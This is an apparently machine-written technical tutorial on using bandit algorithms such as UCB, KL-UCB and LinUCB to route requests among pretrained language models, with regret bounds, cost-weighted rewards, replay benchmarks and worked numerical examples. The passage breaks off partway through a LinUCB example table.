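# UCB, LinUCB, Neural Bandits and Thompson Sampling for Choosing Among Pretrained Models

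## Choosing among pretrained models as a bandit problem

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a decision-maker picks one of several options in each round and receives a reward from that option, without learning what the others would have given. The name comes from lever-operated casino slot machines, which is why researchers call the options arms.

A system that can call several large pretrained models faces a bandit problem. The models differ in what they do well and, far more, in price, so the system must choose which one answers each request. It receives and pays for only that model's answer. Engineers call this task routing and the component that makes the choice a router. They also call the task model selection, which statisticians mostly use to mean choosing what class of model to fit to data. In routing, every candidate is already trained, and outsiders often can't inspect it because it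 sits behind a provider's interface. The only decision is which model to call.

### The loop and its terms

With K models to choose from, step t of the process runs as follows:

1. A request arrives, and the system computes its context xₜ, a vector of d numbers.
2. The algorithm picks one arm aₜ from the K models.
3. That model answers. The system pays a cost cₜ and receives a reward rₜ.
4. The algorithm updates its estimates for that arm, and the next request arrives.

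The context usually comes from a prompt embedding, a vector produced by a text encoder that places prompts of similar meaning close together. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) runs a small sentence encoder over the prompt, compresses its output to 25 numbers and appends a constant, which gives d = 26. The reward may be a user's rating, a check of whether the task succeeded, or a score from an automated judge, another language model that grades the answer. It can arrive hours after the call. Bandit methods assume that the choice of model does not affect which requests arrive later, an assumption that reinforcement learning in general does not make.

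Researchers measure success by regret, the total expected reward lost compared with always making the best choice. In the form that Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, use, regret over T requests is

Reg(T) = Σₜ ( E[r(xₜ, bₜ)] − E[r(xₜ, aₜ)] ), summed from t = 1 to T,

where bₜ is the arm with the highest expected reward on context xₜ. The expectations matter: an algorithm incurs no regret when the right model happens to give a poor answer.

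The regret formula is simpler if the algorithm ignores context. Let μₐ be the mean reward of arm a, μₘₐₓ the largest of these means, and Δₐ = μₘₐₓ − μₐ the gap of arm a. Expected regret is the sum over all arms of the gap times the expected number of calls, so each call to an inferior model adds that model's gap. Such calls are still necessary because the algorithm cannot identify the inferior models without trying them. Exploitation means choosing the arm with the best current estimate, and exploration means choosing an arm with a lower estimate to learn more about it. An algorithm that only exploits can drop a good model after a few unlucky answers and never correct the mistake, because it stops collecting data on that model.

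All of this follows from bandit feedback, in which the system receives only the chosen model's reward. Under full feedback, it would receive every model's reward on the same request and would not need to explore. But full feedback requires calling and paying for all K models on every request. Sridhar and colleagues measured the value of the missing information by running one linear algorithm with each kind of feedback on three routing benchmarks. With a light penalty on cost, full feedback raised the algorithm's average reward from 0.628 to 0.684 on the first benchmark, from 0.758 to 0.796 on the second and from 0.488 to 0.563 on the third.

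The bandit formulation predates large language models. *Clipper* (Crankshaw, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that serves predictions from several deployed models and treats the choice among them as a multi-armed bandit. Its policy for selecting a single model uses the Exp3 algorithm, which gives every model i an initial weight sᵢ = 1 and calls it with probability pᵢ = sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ. When the chosen model incurs a loss L between 0 and 1, its weight is multiplied by exp(−η L / pᵢ), where η sets the speed of learning. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for partial feedback. If a model receives one request in ten, each of its losses counts ten times, to make up for the requests it did not receive. In a simulation with five image classifiers and 20,000 queries, the best classifier was degraded after 5,000 queries and restored after 10,000. Exp3 shifted queries away from it, gradually returned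 them after the recovery, and made fewer errors than any fixed choice of classifier.

Exp3 makes few assumptions about how rewards arise. The four methods most common in routing today assume more, chiefly that a model's average reward, overall or for a given context, holds still while the algorithm learns it:

- Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) adds a bonus for uncertainty to each model's average reward and calls the model with the highest total.
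- LinUCB does the same, but predicts each model's reward as a linear function of the context.
- Thompson Sampling draws a plausible reward for each model from current beliefs and calls the model with the highest draw.
- Neural bandits put a neural network in place of the linear prediction.

### A pool of three models

Taberner-Miller's experiments give a small example with realistic prices. The pool has one cheap, one mid-priced and one expensive model. The language model DeepSeek-R1 acted as judge and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for reasoning, instruction following and clarity.

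| Model | Mean quality | Cost per request | Gap in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.793 | $0.000029 | 0.139 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.923 | $0.00053 | 0.009 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.932 | $0.015 | 0 |

If quality is the only reward, Gemini is the best arm, and sending a thousand requests to Llama adds 139 units of regret, compared with 9 for Mistral. Ranking the models by price reverses the order, since the same thousand requests cost about 3 cents on Llama, 53 cents on Mistral and 15 dollars on Gemini. The quality gaps also depend somewhat on the judge. Taberner-Miller reports that DeepSeek-R1 spread the models' scores further apart than the other judges did.

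Gemini is the best single model in this pool, but it does not give the best answer to every prompt. An oracle that picks the highest-scoring answer to each prompt averages 0.963, which is 0.031 above Gemini alone, so using context could improve quality by at most 0.031. When its budget did not limit its choices, Taberner-Miller's router reached 96.4% of the oracle's score, or about 0.928. This is slightly below the score from always calling Gemini, so the case for routing on this pool rests on cost.

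Other pools seem to leave more room to gain from choosing among models. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven models with an oracle that picks the best answer to each prompt and, when answers tie, the cheapest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, GPT-4 answered 82.8% correctly and the oracle 95.7%, at about a fourteenth of GPT-4's cost. The oracle seldom used GPT-4 and often chose answers from WizardLM-13B and Mistral-7B, which are right only about half the time but cost very little.

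These oracle figures overstate what a router can achieve, because the oracle picks a model after seeing which answers are right and so benefits from lucky guesses. On WinoGrande, a pronoun resolution test with two options per question, six of the eleven models scored between 0.446 and 0.570, close to chance, yet the oracle scored a perfect 1.0. Six models guessing independently at random would produce at least one right answer on 98% of the questions, but a router could not predict from any context which of them would guess right. The definition of regret avoids this problem by comparing expected rewards. The ideal router under that definition therefore scores below the oracle, but the gap can't be calculated from a table with only one answer per model and question.

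Studies disagree about how much of the remaining room for improvement routers can use. Hu and colleagues trained two simple routers and found that neither clearly beat a baseline that ignores the prompt and picks models at random in the best fixed proportions. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a later comparison with 33 models, found that most routing methods perform similarly and that several, including commercial ones, fail to beat a simple baseline reliably. By contrast, the router in *CARROT* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) beat the best single model by a wide margin on one benchmark and matched GPT-4's accuracy at half its cost on Hu and colleagues' data. All these routers learned from full feedback, which a bandit algorithm does not have.

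### Putting cost into the reward

Since the algorithm maximises a single number, an operator who cares about both quality and money has to combine them. The most direct way is to subtract. Sridhar and colleagues set

r = q − ρ c,

where q is the quality of the answer, c its cost in dollars and ρ the weight on cost, and then clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. The weight has a plain meaning: the operator will pay up to 1/ρ dollars for one full unit of quality. Hu and colleagues write the same trade-off the other way round, as λ times predicted quality minus cost, and call λ the willingness to pay.

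Applied to the averages of the three-model pool, the formula gives a different winner as the weight grows.

| Weight ρ | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Large | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.793 | 0.923 | 0.932 | Gemini |
| 1 | 0.793 | 0.922 | 0.917 | Mistral |
| 50 | 0.792 | 0.897 | 0.182 | Mistral |
| 300 | 0.784 | 0.764 | 0 (clipped) | Llama |

The best model changes when ρ passes the difference in quality between two models divided by their difference in cost. Gemini loses to Mistral once ρ exceeds 0.009 / 0.01447, or about 0.62, and Mistral loses to Llama at about 260. The regret from choosing a given model also changes with ρ. A call to Gemini adds no regret at ρ = 0 but adds 0.71 at ρ = 50. A value of ρ means little without the prices of the models in the pool. Sridhar and colleagues class every ρ up to 300 as low cost sensitivity, but each of these three models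 is the best choice somewhere in that range.

Tsai and Tran (2026), in *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB*, discount quality by a factor instead:

r = q · exp(−λ c̃), with c̃ = log(1 + c) / log(1 + Cₘₐₓ),

where Cₘₐₓ is the highest cost in the data. If Gemini's average cost stands in for Cₘₐₓ, Mistral overtakes Gemini at λ ≈ 0.01 and Llama overtakes Mistral at λ ≈ 4.5. At λ = 1 the three rewards are 0.791 for Llama, 0.891 for Mistral and 0.343 for Gemini. A worthless answer earns zero under this rule whatever it cost. The subtractive rule would charge for it as well, except that clipping lifts the reward back to zero. The logarithm does less than one might expect, because for costs of a cent or so log(1 + c) is nearly equal to c.

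Taberner-Miller's logarithm applies to the price itself, so it has a larger effect. The scale runs from $0.0001 to $0.10 per thousand tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill). This is a thousandfold range, so each tenfold rise in price adds one third to the penalty term. At the default weight of 0.3, a model ten times as expensive must be better by 0.1 to compete. On this scale, the two price steps in the example are similar in size, at 18-fold from Llama to Mistral and 28-fold from Mistral to Gemini, whereas in dollars the second step is 29 times the first. Two operators who both say they penalise cost moderately may therefore end up with different best models only because their formulas differ.

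A router can also leave cost out of the reward and account for it only when choosing a model. Taberner-Miller's router learns only quality and subtracts the price term when it compares models. Somerstep and colleagues estimate quality and cost separately for every model and combine them only at the end, so an operator can change the weight without refitting. They also point out that prices alone do not determine the cost of a request in advance, because the length of an open-ended answer varies with the model and the prompt.

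### Testing on stored answers

Experiments on live traffic are expensive and hard to repeat, so researchers test routing algorithms by replay. They first run every model on every prompt in a collection and store the scores and costs in a table. The test program then passes each prompt's context to the algorithm and looks up the entry for the model it chooses. The algorithm receives only that entry, but the experimenter has the whole table and can compute exactly how much each choice lost against the alternatives. Tsai and Tran replay 36,497 prompts in 20 slices and retrain their network after each slice. Taberner-Miller uses 11,983 prompts from nine public test sets. She prepares starting estimates on 8,374 of them, tunes settings on 1,785 and evaluates on the remaining 1,824, repeating the evaluation with 20 random seeds.

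Replay omits many of the difficulties of running a live service. Every request gets an immediate reward, a stored answer gets the same score each time, and models change only when the experimenter edits the table. Taberner-Miller lists the offline setting and the noiseless judge among the limits of her results. The prompts also come from a handful of test sets with distinct formats, so an algorithm may do well largely by recognising which test set a prompt belongs to. Requests to a real service are unlikely to fall into such distinct groups.

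Three such tables recur. RouterBench, from Hu and colleagues, holds 405,467 stored answers from eleven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, three versions of Claude, Llama 2 and Mixtral, on tests of common sense, knowledge, conversation, mathematics and coding. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) notes that 57 of RouterBench's 64 tasks are MMLU subjects, and splits the prompts 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets. Sridhar and colleagues split them 70/10/20, so RouterBench scores from different papers are not strictly comparable. SPROUT, which Somerstep and colleagues released with CARROT, has 44,241 prompts and 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several of the Llama 3 family. Its prompts cover science, mathematics, reasoning, questions about supplied documents, and user-style instructions written by GPT-4. The third table covers 18 downloadable models from Open LLM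 Leaderboard v2, a public ranking on six tests. Most of those tests score the likelihood a model assigns to given answers, so the model generates no text and its cost is a known function of prompt length.

The averages that Sridhar and colleagues computed for these tables, set beside the three-model pool, show how much quality a cheaper model gives up.

| Data | Models | Strongest on average | A cheaper candidate |
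|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | GPT-4: 0.781 at $0.0032 | GPT-3.5: 0.619 at $0.00024 |
| SPROUT | 13 | GPT-4o: 0.845 at $0.0049 | GPT-4o-mini: 0.808 at $0.00034 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 18 | Qwen2-72B: 0.559 at $0.00067 | Qwen2.5-7B: 0.423 at $0.00022 |
| Taberner-Miller's pool | 3 | Gemini-2.5-Pro: 0.932 at $0.015 | Mistral-Large: 0.923 at $0.00053 |

On RouterBench, cutting cost thirteenfold lowers quality by 0.16. On SPROUT, a slightly larger cut lowers it by 0.04, and in the three-model pool, a 28-fold cut lowers it by less than 0.01. The comparison is rough because the prompts and judges differ, but where a cheap model loses so little quality, finding the right single model already achieves most of the saving.

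*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for ranking finished routers, including commercial ones, not for training them. It contains 8,400 queries from 23 datasets, spread over nine domains and 44 categories using the Dewey Decimal library system. Difficulty is graded by how many of 42 models answer a query correctly, and a query is hard if at most four do. The ranking combines accuracy with the logarithm of cost and gives accuracy most of the weight. A bandit algorithm could be ranked once it has learned, but the ranking would not account for the poor choices it made while learning.

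Many of the models in these tables are two or more generations old. GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 date from 2023, and most of SPROUT's pool dates from 2024. A replay can still show that one algorithm learns faster than another on the same table. But the performance gaps and price ratios are specific to the models of that period, and an algorithm's advantage may depend on them. For example, it is easier to tell GPT-4 from Llama 2 than Gemini-2.5-Pro from Mistral-Large.

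## Upper Confidence Bound: finding the single best model

If a router ignores the prompt, each model has a single mean reward over all traffic. The router then has to find the model with the highest mean without wasting many requests on the others. Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) algorithms do this with a bonus that shrinks as a model receives more calls.

### Optimism

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) calls the principle behind UCB "optimism in face of uncertainty". The algorithm considers the states of the world consistent with its data, assumes the most favourable one is true, and makes the best choice under that assumption. In routing, each model's score is the highest mean reward that is plausible given its past results, and the router calls the model with the highest score.

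The argument for this rule is that a wrong choice corrects itself, which doesn't happen when a router only exploits. Suppose the router calls an inferior model. That model's score must have been at least as high as the best model's score, which was very probably at least the best model's true mean. The inferior model's score therefore exceeded its own true mean by at least its gap to the best model. A score can be that far off only while the model has had few calls. Each call therefore either goes to the best model and loses nothing, or adds evidence that makes the same mistake less likely.

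### The UCB1 score

The standard version is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. It calls every model once and from then on calls the model with the highest value of

Uₐ = μ̂ₐ + √(2 ln t / nₐ),

where μ̂ₐ is the average reward of model a so far, nₐ the number of calls it has received and t the number of requests served.

The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from the true mean. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1,

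P(μ̂ ≤ μ − ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

The designer chooses how small this probability should be and solves for ε. Auer and his co-authors chose t⁻⁴. Setting exp(−2nε²) = t⁻⁴ gives 2nε² = 4 ln t, so ε = √(2 ln t / n). The proof has to cover every possible pair of call counts for the best model and the model it is compared with, because the number of calls a model has received depends on its earlier rewards. There are up to t² such pairs, and t⁻⁴ is small enough that the error probabilities still have a finite sum over all t.

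UCB1 can call an inferior model a at step t only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The best model's average is below its true mean by more than its bonus.
- Model a's average is above its true mean by more than its bonus.
- Model a's bonus is still more than half its gap, so that Δₐ < 2√(2 ln t / nₐ).

The first two are the rare events that Hoeffding's inequality controls. Over any number of requests they account for at most π²/3, or about 3.3, expected calls to model a. The third condition fails for good once nₐ reaches 8 ln T / Δₐ², where T is the total number of requests. The expected number of calls to model a is therefore at most

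8 ln T / Δₐ² + 1 + π²/3.

Multiplying the bound on how often each inferior model is chosen by that model's gap, then summing over the inferior models, gives a regret bound whose main term is 8 ln T · Σₐ 1/Δₐ. This bound grows logarithmically with the number of requests T, so it increases by the same amount from 10,000 to 100,000 requests as from 1,000 to 10,000.

The guarantee requires rewards to fall in a known range and each model's expected reward to stay the same regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Auer and colleagues note that the rewards of different models may depend on one another, which matters for routing because a hard prompt tends to lower every model's score. But the guarantee no longer applies when similar prompts arrive in blocks. If a customer submits ten thousand coding questions in a row, each model's expected reward during that block differs from its long-run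 mean.

### The guarantee applied to three models

In Taberner-Miller's pool, with quality as the only reward, Llama's gap is 0.139 and Mistral's is 0.009. For a million requests (ln T ≈ 13.8), the main term of the bound is about 5,700 calls for Llama and about 1,360,000 for Mistral. Mistral's figure exceeds the number of requests, so the bound doesn't guarantee that UCB1 will distinguish Mistral from Gemini within a million requests.

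UCB1 always calls the model with the highest score, which lowers that score, so over time the three scores stay about equal. If each model's average is close to its true mean, we can estimate the number of calls to each model just by setting the scores equal.

| Requests | Calls to Llama | Calls to Mistral | Calls to Gemini | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 140 | 410 | 450 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 470 | 4,080 | 5,440 | 103 |
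| 100,000 | 930 | 30,800 | 68,300 | 406 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,320 | 129,000 | 870,000 | 1,340 |

Llama gets about a quarter of the calls that the bound allows, because the bound covers the case in which Llama's average is too high by a full bonus, which doesn't happen in a typical run. Mistral still receives almost a third of the first hundred thousand requests, but this adds little regret. Even if all million requests went to Mistral, the regret would be 9,000, compared with a total reward of 932,000 from sending them all to Gemini.

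The same reasoning limits the regret from an inferior model with any gap Δ. That regret can't exceed ΔT, because the model can't receive more than T calls, and it also can't exceed roughly 8 ln T / Δ. The two limits are equal at Δ = √(8 ln T / T), which is 0.0105 for a million requests, and there they allow a regret of about 10,500. This is the worst case, because UCB loses less reward per mistake when the gap is smaller and makes fewer mistakes when it is larger. Mistral's gap is close to this worst case, in which the regret is about 1% of the total reward.

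Each such mistake also saves the operator 1.4 cents, so it is unclear whether it should count as a mistake. Adding a cost penalty changes the gaps and the number of calls that UCB1 needs. On Taberner-Miller's logarithmic scale, the three prices are 0, 0.333 and 0.583. At her default weight, Mistral scores highest at 0.823, followed by Llama at 0.793 and Gemini at 0.757.

| Reward | Best model | Gaps of the others | UCB1's limit on calls per million |
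|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | Gemini | Mistral 0.009, Llama 0.139 | Mistral none, Llama 5,700 |
| Quality − 0.3 × log-scaled price | Mistral | Llama 0.030, Gemini 0.066 | Llama 122,000, Gemini 25,000 |
| Quality − 50 × dollars | Mistral | Llama 0.105, Gemini 0.715 | Llama 10,000, Gemini 220 |

A cost penalty can make the problem much easier, as in the last row, where UCB1 needs few calls to rule out Gemini. But at a weight of about 0.62 per dollar, Gemini and Mistral tie exactly, so no amount of data would separate them. If the router leaves cost out of the reward and subtracts it only when comparing models, the bonus only has to cover uncertainty about quality.

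### How good a bandit algorithm can be

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that some exploration is unavoidable. Take any algorithm whose regret grows slowly on every problem of a given kind, so that it doesn't succeed on one problem by always betting on the same arm. As T grows, it must call each inferior model at least about

ln T / KL(a, best)

times. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data from one distribution can be told apart from data from another. The reason is that the algorithm has to rule out the possibility that model a is secretly the best, and this takes more evidence when a's rewards look much like the best model's. For rewards that are either 0 or 1, with means p and q, the divergence is

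d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The KL divergence is always at least 2(p − q)², so UCB1's upper bound on the number of calls is at least sixteen times the Lai–Robbins lower bound.

Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, closed this gap by building the divergence into the score. KL-UCB gives each model the largest q between its average and 1 that satisfies

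nₐ d(μ̂ₐ, q) ≤ ln t + c ln ln t.

The proof uses c = 3, but the paper recommends c = 0 in practice. Finding q takes a few steps of Newton's method. For 0-or-1 rewards, such as whether a test suite passes, the number of calls to each inferior model matches the Lai–Robbins bound as T grows. For other rewards between 0 and 1, the bound for 0-or-1 rewards with the same means is an upper limit on these calls as T grows, because 0-or-1 rewards are the most spread out of all rewards with a given mean.

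KL-UCB differs most from UCB1 when average rewards are near 1, as they are for good models. Suppose Mistral has an average of 0.923 after handling 100 of the first 1,000 requests. UCB1 adds a bonus of 0.372, which gives a score of 1.295, although no reward can exceed 1. KL-UCB with c = 0 gives a score of 0.986. In the rough calculation above, UCB1's scores for all three models stay above 1 for about the first 7,300 requests.

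The table below compares the main terms of the guarantees for a million requests. The middle row covers a version of UCB that Garivier and Cappé also analysed, whose bonus, √(ln t / 2n), is half of UCB1's.

| Method | Calls to Llama | Calls to Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 5,700 | no limit |
| UCB with half the bonus | 360 | 85,000 |
| KL-UCB | 135 | 22,500 |

These figures leave out smaller terms that still matter at this scale. With c = 3, the extra 3 ln ln T is more than half of ln T. For two arms that succeed 90% and 80% of the time, theory predicts that KL-UCB will call the worse arm a little less than half as often as UCB with the halved bonus. In simulations, KL-UCB did call the worse arm less often, but the difference was smaller than predicted.

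### Widening and narrowing the bonus

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi write the bonus for rewards between 0 and 1 as √(α ln t / 2n), so that α sets the width and UCB1 corresponds to α = 4. Their regret bound for α > 2 is the sum over inferior models of

(2α / Δₐ) ln T + α / (α − 2).

Widening the bonus raises the first term, which accounts for checking inferior models more often than necessary. Narrowing it towards α = 2 makes the second term grow without limit, because it becomes harder to rule out that the algorithm stops choosing the best model after an unlucky start. The halved bonus corresponds to α = 1, which this bound does not cover. Garivier and Cappé's finer analysis shows that the halved bonus is safe if its ln t becomes ln t + 3 ln ln t.

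If the bonus is too small, the router can drop a good model and not return to it for a long time. While a model receives no calls, its bonus grows only in proportion to √(ln t). The bonus doubles only when t rises to its fourth power, so a good model dropped at request 100 doesn't get twice the bonus until request 100 million. Most runs avoid this, and their results look excellent, but a few go wrong early and lose reward on nearly every request.

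UCB1's default is cautious because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the rewards. It must hold even for a model that earns 1 on half its requests and 0 on the rest, which gives the highest possible variance, 1/4. Judges' scores usually vary much less. In Taberner-Miller's data, most lie between 0.8 and 1.0. If rewards follow a bell curve with known variance σ², the Lai–Robbins requirement becomes 2σ² ln T / Δ². With a standard deviation of 0.14, Mistral would need about 6,700 calls out of a million requests, less than a third of KL-UCB's figure. KL-UCB accounts for the mean but not the observed spread, so it is also more cautious than such scores require.

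Auer and colleagues therefore proposed UCB1-Tuned, which replaces the bonus with

√((ln t / nₐ) · min(1/4, Vₐ)),

where Vₐ is the observed variance plus a margin of √(2 ln t / nₐ). It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, though they could not prove a regret bound for it. Much of the improvement probably has little to do with measuring variance. The cap of 1/4 alone makes the bonus 2.8 times narrower than UCB1's from the start, while the margin in Vₐ takes thousands of calls to become small.

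Garivier and Cappé found that UCB1-Tuned did far better than both UCB and KL-UCB when most rewards were small compared with their range, but they also called it very risky. In the two-arm simulation, its average result was only slightly worse than KL-UCB's, but its worst runs were much worse. They needed 50,000 repetitions to measure this reliably, and with 1,000 or fewer, risky algorithms tended to look better than they were. Routing experiments seldom repeat a test nearly that often. Taberner-Miller's 20 random seeds are enough to compare averages, but they would probably miss a failure that occurs once in a few hundred runs.

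*Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation (2012)* offers a safer way to use the spread. When rewards take a limited number of values, such as a judge's grades from one to five, its empirical KL-UCB uses the full distribution of observed grades instead of their average. Each score requires solving a small optimisation problem, which takes negligible time compared with a call to a language model. The section "Setting the confidence width and the prior" explains how to set the width from an operator's own data.

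### Low regret or a confident answer

UCB never commits to a single model. As it serves requests, it continues to try the inferior models, though less and less often. Some operators need a definite answer, for example before they sign a contract with one provider. Finding the single best model is called best-arm identification. In its fixed-confidence form, as *Open Problem* (2023) defines it, the experimenter may stop at any time and name a model, but the probability of naming the wrong one must stay below a chosen level δ.

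Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple estimate of how many calls it takes to find the better of two models. If the operator calls each model n times on separate random requests and picks the one with the higher average, the chance of error is at most exp(−nΔ²). To keep that chance within δ = 5%, separating Gemini from Llama takes 155 calls to each. Separating Gemini from Mistral takes 37,000 calls to each and costs about $575, nearly all of it for Gemini.

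Such a test can use fewer calls by dividing them unequally among the arms. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) shows that every problem has an optimal set of proportions in which to call the arms. Its Track-and-Stop algorithm estimates these proportions as it runs, adjusts its calls to match them and stops when the evidence is strong enough. As δ shrinks, the number of calls it needs approaches the theoretical minimum.

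An algorithm with low regret rarely calls the second-best model, so it is slow to collect enough evidence to identify the best one with confidence. Minimising regret suits a live service, where every poor answer reaches a user and nobody has to make a final decision. Identifying the best model is more useful in a trial before launch, because the operator will keep the winner for months and poor answers cost only the price of the call.

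A service loses almost nothing by mixing two nearly equal models, but identifying the better one takes more calls as the gap between them shrinks. The standard theory assumes a single best arm. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) extends Track-and-Stop to exact ties, but only when the number of tied winners is known in advance. An operator choosing between Gemini and Mistral would do better to decide beforehand what difference in quality is worth paying for, and to stop once the test has ruled out a larger one.

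### When the score is not an average

Everything so far depends on the reward being an average over individual answers. Some measures of quality aren't. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common score for image generators, compares a whole collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. A neural network turns each image into a vector of features, and the distance is

‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^½),

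where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features, g stands for generated and r for real. Lower is better. A single image has no covariance and so no FID of its own. Estimates from small samples are also biased, by an amount that differs between generators, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply.

*A Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to Online Selection and Evaluation of Generative Models* (Hu, Leung and Farnia, 2024) keeps the principle of optimism but calculates the bonus differently. Its FD-UCB algorithm bounds the error in the estimated mean and covariance of the features, calculates how much that error could change the Fréchet distance, and subtracts that amount from the estimated distance. It then calls the generator with the lowest result. The bonus depends on how varied each generator's output is, which the algorithm estimates from the images it has already received. The proof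 assumes that the features either follow a normal distribution or have bounded length.

The second algorithm, IS-UCB, uses the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across images. Entropy measures this variety as a sum of terms −p ln p over the classes, and each term is largest at p = 1/e. IS-UCB therefore moves every estimated class probability towards 1/e by its margin of error, which gives the highest entropy consistent with the data.

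Hu, Leung and Farnia had each algorithm request five images at a time for 1,000 steps, or 5,000 images in total. A reliable score usually takes 10,000 to 50,000 images. They compared their methods with a greedy rule and with a naive UCB whose bonus ignored the generated data. FD-UCB had lower regret than both, and the naive UCB took much longer to settle on the best generator. On a set of 20 generators whose output differed in variety, the naive and greedy methods kept requesting images from some that produced little variety, while IS-UCB did not. The generators all made images, and the audio and video tests used artificially degraded clips. Operators of language models have similar measures that describe a collection of responses, such as the variety of answers across users and the response time that 95% of requests stay under. Each would need its own bonus.

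### One ranking for all prompts

UCB estimates a single average reward for each model, so in the long run it sends almost every request to the same one. In the three-model pool with quality as the reward, that model is Gemini. The oracle's lead over Gemini of 0.031 per request adds up to 31,000 over a million requests, while the reward lost while learning was only 1,340 in the rough calculation above. Tuning UCB's bonus cannot recover any of that 31,000, though part of it is luck.

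The loss can be larger when price matters. On the school mathematics problems in Taberner-Miller's data, all three models average about 0.86 or more, so Llama could answer many of them at a five-hundredth of Gemini's price. UCB cannot detect this because it combines Llama's scores on these problems with its low scores on others into a single average. An operator could run a separate copy of UCB for each type of request, but would have to define the types in advance, and each copy would learn only from its own share of the traffic.

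## LinUCB: a linear prediction for each prompt

LinUCB needs a list of prompt features but no predefined request types. For each model, it learns how much each feature raises or lowers the reward, so the reward for one answer also improves its predictions for similar prompts.

Predicting rewards for each prompt is useful because the best model varies from prompt to prompt. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026), which routes questions about images, gives the example of a model that reads text in pictures very well but fails at spatial reasoning. In *OrcaRouter*, Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026) estimated how much prompt features help when choosing among ten language models, using RouterArena's score for accuracy and cost. A linear model without prompt features sent every request to DeepSeek-chat and scored 70.3. A linear model that used the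 features and learned from every model's reward on the test prompts scored 74.1, and an oracle scored 80.7.

A linear model has few parameters, so it can learn from little data, and a short formula gives its uncertainty about any prompt.

### One regression per model

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced LinUCB to choose which story to show each visitor to Yahoo's front page. For routing, LinUCB assumes that model a's expected reward on a prompt with features x is xᵀθₐ, a sum of the features weighted by θₐ. It estimates the weights by ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖θₐ‖² to least squares to pull the weights towards zero. Without the penalty, the weights would have no unique solution until the model had answered at least d prompts, where d is the number of features.

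For each model, LinUCB stores a d × d matrix Aₐ, which starts as λ times the identity matrix I, and a vector bₐ, which starts at zero. Li and colleagues set λ = 1. Each request then takes four steps:

1. Compute the estimated weights θ̂ₐ = Aₐ⁻¹bₐ for every model.
2. Give every model the score Uₐ = xᵀθ̂ₐ + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x).
3. Call the model with the highest score and observe its reward r.
4. For that model only, add xxᵀ to Aₐ and rx to bₐ.

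The matrix summarizes the prompts the model has answered, and the vector combines those prompts with their rewards. The regression needs only the matrix and the vector, so the router can discard old prompts.

The second term of the score is the bonus for uncertainty. If every prompt had the same features, with length 1, the bonus after n calls would be α/√(n + 1), which shrinks at the same rate as UCB1's. When prompts vary, a model's bonus shrinks only for the kinds of prompt it has answered. A model that has answered a thousand maths questions and no legal ones gets a small bonus on maths and a large one on law. If rewards are linear in the features with Gaussian noise, and the weights have a Gaussian prior centred on zero, √(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x) is proportional to the standard deviation of the predicted reward. However, Aₐ does not depend on the rewards, so a model with erratic results gets the same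 bonus as one with steady results if both have answered the same prompts.

Inverting a d × d matrix takes on the order of d³ operations. Because each answer only adds xxᵀ to the matrix, a router can update the inverse directly with the Sherman–Morrison formula:

(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹x)(A⁻¹x)ᵀ / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x).

This takes on the order of d² operations, as does scoring each model. Memory also grows as d². One inverse holds 676 numbers for 26 features and about 180,000 (1.4 megabytes) for the 424 features that Bao and colleagues use. Li and colleagues suggested a different shortcut, recomputing the inverses only from time to time. In Taberner-Miller's router, with three models and 26 features, choosing a model and updating its statistics takes 43 microseconds. Encoding the prompt brings the total to 9.8 milliseconds, so LinUCB accounts for less than half a percent of the router's delay.

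### An example with two features

Suppose each prompt has two features, a constant 1 and a number that is 1 for maths questions and 0 for everything else. A maths question is then x = (1, 1) and any other prompt is x = (1, 0). The router chooses between a small model and a large one, and the reward already includes cost. The small model's reward is 0.8 on maths and 0.4 on other prompts. The large model's reward is 0.6 on maths, where it writes long and expensive solutions, and 0.7 on other prompts. With λ = 1, α = 1 and no noise, the first seven rounds go as follows.

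| Round | Request | Small: predicted | Small: score | Large: predicted | Large: score | Called | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | maths | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | Small (tie) | 0.8 |
| 2 | maths | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0 | 1.41 | Large | 0.6 |
| 3 | other | 0.27 | 1.08 | 0.20 | 1.02 | Small | 0.4 |
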